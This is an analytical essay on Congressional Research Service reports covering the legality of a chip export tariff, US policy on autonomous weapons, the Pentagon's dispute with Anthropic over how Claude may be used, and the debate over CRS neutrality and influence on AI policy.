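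Trump based the tariff on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has accepted that this power includes charging fees and duties. Critics can argue that the tariff was never meant to adjust imports, since it exempts chips for American data centres, consumer products and most other domestic uses. Supporters can reply that it might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that companies could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. Courts have traditionally given presidents some deference on tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision may have weakened it.

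The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bans any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Opponents of the tariff can point out that the government issued it and the new licensing rule a day apart, as two parts of one deal. Defenders can respond that a tariff on imports is not a licence fee, especially if it also applies to some chips that stay in the United States and doesn't apply to American-made chips that are exported. No court appears to have interpreted the ban, so CRS finds it hard to predict how one would rule.

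The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has applied this ban to taxes on closely related services, such as insurance for export shipments, but it allows general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else. It helps the government's case that customs officers collect the 25% when the chips arrive, not when they leave, but the chips probably would not enter the country without the testing requirement, so a court might see them as already on their way to China. The government could also defend the charge as payment for a service, but a charge based on a chip's value is unlikely to qualify.

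The government's defence is much the same under all three laws and depends on the charge not matching exports to China exactly. Customs records would weaken that defence under each law if they showed that the tariff had been collected only on chips bound for China.

A court may never rule on these arguments, because CRS finds it "uncertain who might have standing", the legal right to bring a case. The chip companies have little reason to sue, because if they won, the government could refuse to license their sales. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January 2026, but they sought its records, not an end to the arrangement. The decision may therefore fall to Congress, which could amend either statute to allow or forbid such charges but could not authorise an export tax. H.R. 6875 would generally prohibit licences to sell certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one by law.

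### Autonomous weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons comes mainly from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and substantially revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service brief *Defense Primer* (IF11150), last updated on March 26, 2026, explains the directive. The directive defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The definition depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. A weapon that an operator can monitor and stop is "human-supervised", while one that attacks only targets chosen by a person is "semi-autonomous".

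CRS points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, had told reporters when the department revised its directive on autonomous weapons that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Part of the confusion comes from the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must control the weapon manually. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to spend two hours finding and destroying air-defence radars in a certain area without further instructions. Nobody approves each strike, but the commander has used judgment in deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. The appropriate level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation.

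The directive restricts these weapons mainly through testing and approval. A system must work as intended in realistic conditions, and if it changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Three senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development, and three must approve it before it is used in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need", but Congress now requires the department to report any waiver.

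CRS has become less definite about whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Defense Primer* (2022) said that the country "does not currently have" them and was not developing them. The January 2025 version said that the country "is not known to currently have" them. The March 2026 version said that senior officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether the United States has developed or is developing them.

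The questions for Congress also changed. In 2025 CRS asked whether the United States should "initiate or accelerate" its own development of these weapons. In 2026 it asked whether to "slow or accelerate" development, which suggests that some is under way. These changes do not prove that the United States has the weapons, because CRS might have chosen the same wording if officials had only stopped discussing the subject.

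In the 2021 version of its companion brief on a possible treaty, *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Congressional Research Service cited a Pentagon advisory board's finding that the United States had developed such weapons in the 1980s but no longer had any. The February 2025 version omits this finding.

The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (IF11294, 2025) lists 29 states that support a ban and 11 that oppose one, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, India and Israel. Supporters of a ban doubt that autonomous weapons can distinguish civilians from combatants or that anyone would be accountable for the weapons' mistakes. The United States argues that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that existing law is enough to govern them.

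China wants to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon would qualify only if it were lethal, impossible to stop, capable of indiscriminate killing and able to learn by itself. Analysts cited by CRS say such weapons would already be illegal, so the ban China supports would add little. The talks take place under a UN convention on conventional weapons and proceed by consensus, so any major military power can block a stronger agreement.

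In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on June 5, 2026, after the March version of IF11150, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by September 3 and to review it every year. Readers may therefore need to check the directive's date before relying on the passages that CRS quotes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a broader definition that would cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that strikes them.

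Congress has considered writing its own rules, partly because of unease over the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes provisions that the Senate Armed Services Committee added to its draft of the annual defence bill in June. They would keep the "human judgment" standard and also require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selects targets. They would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion.

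The Senate draft also supports wider use of autonomous weapons and would create a military command for them. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organising it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

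## How far to rely on the reports and what effect they have in Congress

The Congressional Research Service's In Focus report *Federal Government and Anthropic* (IF13217) is a hard test of how well CRS keeps up with events. CRS published it on May 5, 2026, and revised it on July 31 and October 14, while the dispute behind it was still in the courts.

### The dispute between the government and Anthropic

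In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic and three other AI companies. The department later reportedly asked the companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It said that such surveillance would violate fundamental rights and that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons.

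On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security, and told defence contractors to end all business with it. On June 12, the Commerce Department separately required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, even those in the United States, from using its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and restored them after the department lifted the restriction on June 30.

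The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged them in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one statute (10 U.S.C. §3252) on August 27, along with Hegseth's order to contractors, because they violated the First and Fifth Amendments and the law on how agencies make decisions. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging.

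On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other statute (41 U.S.C. §4713). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of defence work, but they don't let it force contractors to drop Anthropic altogether.

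Both rulings could still change. The government planned to appeal the first, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the second. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive, which is a small number to base a forecast on.

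### What CRS changed in its brief

The news site MeriTalk (2026) and Legis1 described the July version of IF13217. The table compares their accounts with the May and October texts.

| | May 5 | July 31 | October 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main new events | First court orders, in March and April | Export restriction imposed and lifted in June | Court rulings of August and September |
| Legislation CRS suggested | Rules for sensitive uses of AI, such as public surveillance | The same, plus a general approach to regulating AI | The same as in July |
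| Alternative to acting | Wait for the courts | Wait for the courts | Wait for an agreement or more legal action |

The options changed much less than the facts. In every version, CRS suggested that Congress look into the Pentagon's authority to make the designation. A small edit did alter one option. The legislation CRS suggested for sensitive uses of AI concerned "privacy and security" in May and "safety and security" by October, although the example was still public surveillance, which most people would consider a privacy issue.

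CRS also cut material, probably to keep the brief to two pages. It dropped Microsoft's court filing in support of Anthropic, a trade group's view that such designations should be reserved for foreign adversaries, and a line from Stanford's 2025 AI Index about AI's difficulty with complex reasoning. The most significant cut was a question about whether restricting Claude would make government services that use AI less reliable. The five remaining questions are all about AI companies or government purchasing, not the people who depend on those services.

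CRS corrected at least one mistake in its revisions. The May version dated a report by Britain's AI Security Institute to December 2024, a year too early, and the July version had the right date.

The October version is accurate on the main events but short on legal detail. CRS gives the legal grounds for the California ruling but leaves out Lin's criticism of the government's evidence. It reports the result in the D.C. Circuit but not the split vote or the reasoning. It also doesn't mention Anthropic's request for a rehearing, filed the day before.

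The account of how the dispute began has a more serious gap. CRS quotes Anthropic's reasons for refusing both uses, but neither the May nor the October version mentions the Pentagon's request to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" or explains why the department wanted this. That information is in the companion CRS Insight, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026, IN12669). In it, Kelley Sayler cites press reports that Anthropic had asked how the military was using Claude. Pentagon officials reportedly worried that the company might object to some operations and try to limit them.

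The Insight is also the better source on weapons. Sayler notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any other frontier model, in autonomous weapons. As far as the public record shows, the disagreement was therefore about what the military might do later. Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. It had only required the department to report changes to its directive on autonomous weapons within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

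But in the April 21 version of the Insight, CRS wrongly wrote that the D.C. Circuit's refusal on April 8 to pause the Pentagon's action had undone the California court's injunction. The D.C. Circuit was considering a different designation and has no authority over a California trial court. CRS described the two cases correctly in IF13217 two weeks later.

In a disclaimer at the end of the first version of the Insight, from March 13, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) warns readers not to rely on its reports for anything beyond understanding what it has told Congress. Most readers don't need to be that strict, because both papers are good guides to which statutes, court cases and directives matter. Anyone who needs to know what a court decided will still need to read the ruling.

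### The dispute over neutrality

Critics of CRS complain that it has become reluctant to reach conclusions, though few of them want to change the rules that bar it from recommending policies. First Branch Forecast, the newsletter associated with the open-government advocate Daniel Schuman, traces the reluctance to cuts in the 1990s and to a 2004 memo that required "neutrality" from staff when they spoke in public. Staff said at the time that this meant they had to "take no positions and reach no conclusions".

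Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst, has said that conclusions became "verboten" in reports, and that for a time managers told analysts not to end a report with a section called "conclusion". He said he quit partly because of this pressure and partly because of the time he spent on constituents' questions (Kosar 2015). In 2019 the president of the CRS staff union told a House committee that analysts censored themselves because they feared how managers would react. She said that reviewers told some of them to "focus only on what others have said".

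The critics' best-known example is a 2012 report on tax policy by Thomas Hungerford. CRS withdrew it after some members of Congress objected to its conclusions, and later reissued it with softer language but the same conclusions. The case shows that complaints from members could get a paper withdrawn, though not that they could change its findings. Like most of the critics' evidence, it dates from before 2020. CRS has had a new director since 2024, although First Branch Forecast believes that some of the old management culture survives.

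CRS's directors believe that restraint makes its work usable. *Statement of Mary B. Mazanec* (2019) described CRS as Congress's "trusted resource", serving every member and committee. A Republican and a Democrat on the same committee may use the same CRS paper, which loses much of its value if either can dismiss it as favoring the other side.

In 2009 Morris Davis, a CRS division chief, criticised the government's treatment of detainees in the *Wall Street Journal*, and CRS fired him. The Library of Congress made a similar argument about his case. Its general counsel said that Davis had broken with CRS norms by entering a public controversy, even as a private citizen, according to FAS's *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*.

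The history in First Branch Forecast also supports caution. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they cut CRS's staff by more than 20% and abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology. CRS managers who remembered this had good reason to avoid offending members.

Kosar, a former CRS analyst, argues that CRS cannot avoid offending people. He said in the R Street Institute's *Move to open CRS reports spotlights agency's climate debate* that an analyst "could write the sky is blue" and someone would complain. He and other former analysts asked CRS to change its "objectivity practices" so that experts could draw conclusions. Both sides of the debate want CRS to be nonpartisan, but they disagree about whether it can judge disputed evidence and still have the trust of both parties.

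The papers on Anthropic give some support to each side. In its discussion of innovation in IF13217, CRS reports that trade groups feared "a chilling effect on U.S. innovation" and that former defence officials and others wrote in a letter that the designation "weakens U.S. competitiveness". CRS does not say whether either effect is likely or what evidence would show it. The October version uses "reportedly" six times, four of them in this discussion.

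This is the kind of writing the union described, and it still isn't balanced, because both of those opinions oppose the designation. CRS could have added the D.C. Circuit's view that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. It does give two sides on the export restriction.

CRS had the figures to draw a firmer conclusion about the financial effect on Anthropic. It says only that the government's actions "might not have a significant financial effect". Anthropic said in May that its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, so even the full $200 million Pentagon contract would equal less than 0.5% of a year's revenue. Some caution makes sense because Anthropic might also lose contractors as customers, but CRS could have said that losing the contract itself would have little financial effect.

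The Insight on weapons, by contrast, states flatly that the Pentagon's "human judgment" standard does not require a person to select a weapon's targets. Members who want stricter rules can cite this as evidence of a gap in the policy, and members who support the policy can cite it to show that the military never promised such control. An earlier version of the CRS copyright Sidebar was just as direct about the need for a human author.

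In these examples, CRS is willing to conclude what a rule or a line of cases means, because it can cite a text, but it is much more hesitant about what a policy will do. CRS is therefore more useful on the law than on the economic effects of a decision, though the Insight's mistake about the injunction shows that its confident statements can still be wrong.

CRS may hesitate because it sometimes lacks the data, as well as because it fears complaints. Robert Newlen explained in the Committee on House Administration's *Legislative Proposals to Support Modernizing the Congressional Research Services* (2024) that federal agencies have to answer CRS's requests only when it acts for a committee. When it works for a single member or on its own initiative, it has no formal power to get information. Some agencies told CRS to file public-records requests, and one said it regarded CRS analysts as equivalent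 to the press.

### Evidence of influence on AI policy

Members of Congress credit CRS with improving their work. At that hearing, on March 20, 2024, Representative Derek Kilmer said that his office used CRS regularly and wrote better bills, amendments and letters as a result. He did not name a bill or mention AI.

The hearing also produced unusually good evidence of CRS influencing legislation, because a member publicly connected its work to a particular bill. CRS had reported difficulty getting data from agencies, and Kilmer said this "paved the way" for a bill to give it more access. But the bill was about CRS's own powers, on which it was both the obvious expert and an interested party.

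The evidence on AI is much weaker. Newlen told House appropriators on April 16, 2024 (*Statement of Robert Randolph Newlen*) that CRS attorneys had advised congressional clients in fiscal 2023 on intellectual property and privacy concerns raised by AI. CRS also held more than 300 seminars that year, including a series on disruptive technology, with about 13,000 congressional participants in total. This shows that Congress wanted CRS's help, but Newlen did not identify any client or bill, so it does not show that the advice changed a decision.

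In an Insight published on March 13, 2026, CRS suggested that Congress could write the requirements of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included the directive's "human judgment" standard in its draft defence bill. The timing is consistent with CRS having influenced the committee, but there are simpler explanations. The directive was long established, and some lawmakers had already called for rules on military AI before CRS published the Insight.

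Some of the bills also came before the paper. In its April revision, CRS added references to three bills, two of them from the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025. For at least those two, the influence can only have run from Congress to CRS. Other proposals go further than the option CRS described. MeriTalk's article on the July version of IF13217 listed several bills, including Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, which would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation. The directive does not require such authorisation.

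Two larger efforts in Congress are natural places to look for CRS's influence. In the autumn of 2023, Senate leaders held nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings with company executives, researchers and advocates. A bipartisan House task force on AI published its report in December 2024. Newlen mentioned neither effort in his April 2024 testimony, but this is weak evidence about CRS's role. Most of his examples were from fiscal 2023, which ended after only the first forum, and the task force had not yet reported when he testified.

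A citation of a CRS paper in the task force's report, a committee report or a floor speech would be useful but limited evidence of the paper's influence, because staff may cite CRS for a definition or a count of bills after deciding what to recommend. To show that a paper changed a decision, a researcher would need further evidence, such as an earlier draft with a different recommendation or an account from someone who took part.

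Proof that CRS influences AI policy is especially hard to find because its advice to individual offices is confidential. An analyst might persuade a senator's staff to drop an unworkable clause before the senator introduces a bill, and the public would see only the finished text. CRS may not know the result either. Newlen told the 2024 hearing that CRS does not ask members how they will use the data they request. The lack of public evidence therefore does not show that CRS has no influence on AI policy, but claims of strong influence also lack support.

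Usage figures do not show how much effect CRS reports have in Congress. Newlen said that CRS's most popular report was its list of the officials who handle relations with Congress at each agency, which staff use to find the right person to call. First Branch Forecast notes that researchers have rarely observed how congressional offices use information, and that staff are under pressure not to answer surveys. It suggests as a model a 2017 study by the UK Parliament's science office, which surveyed 157 people to examine the role of research in Parliament's work.
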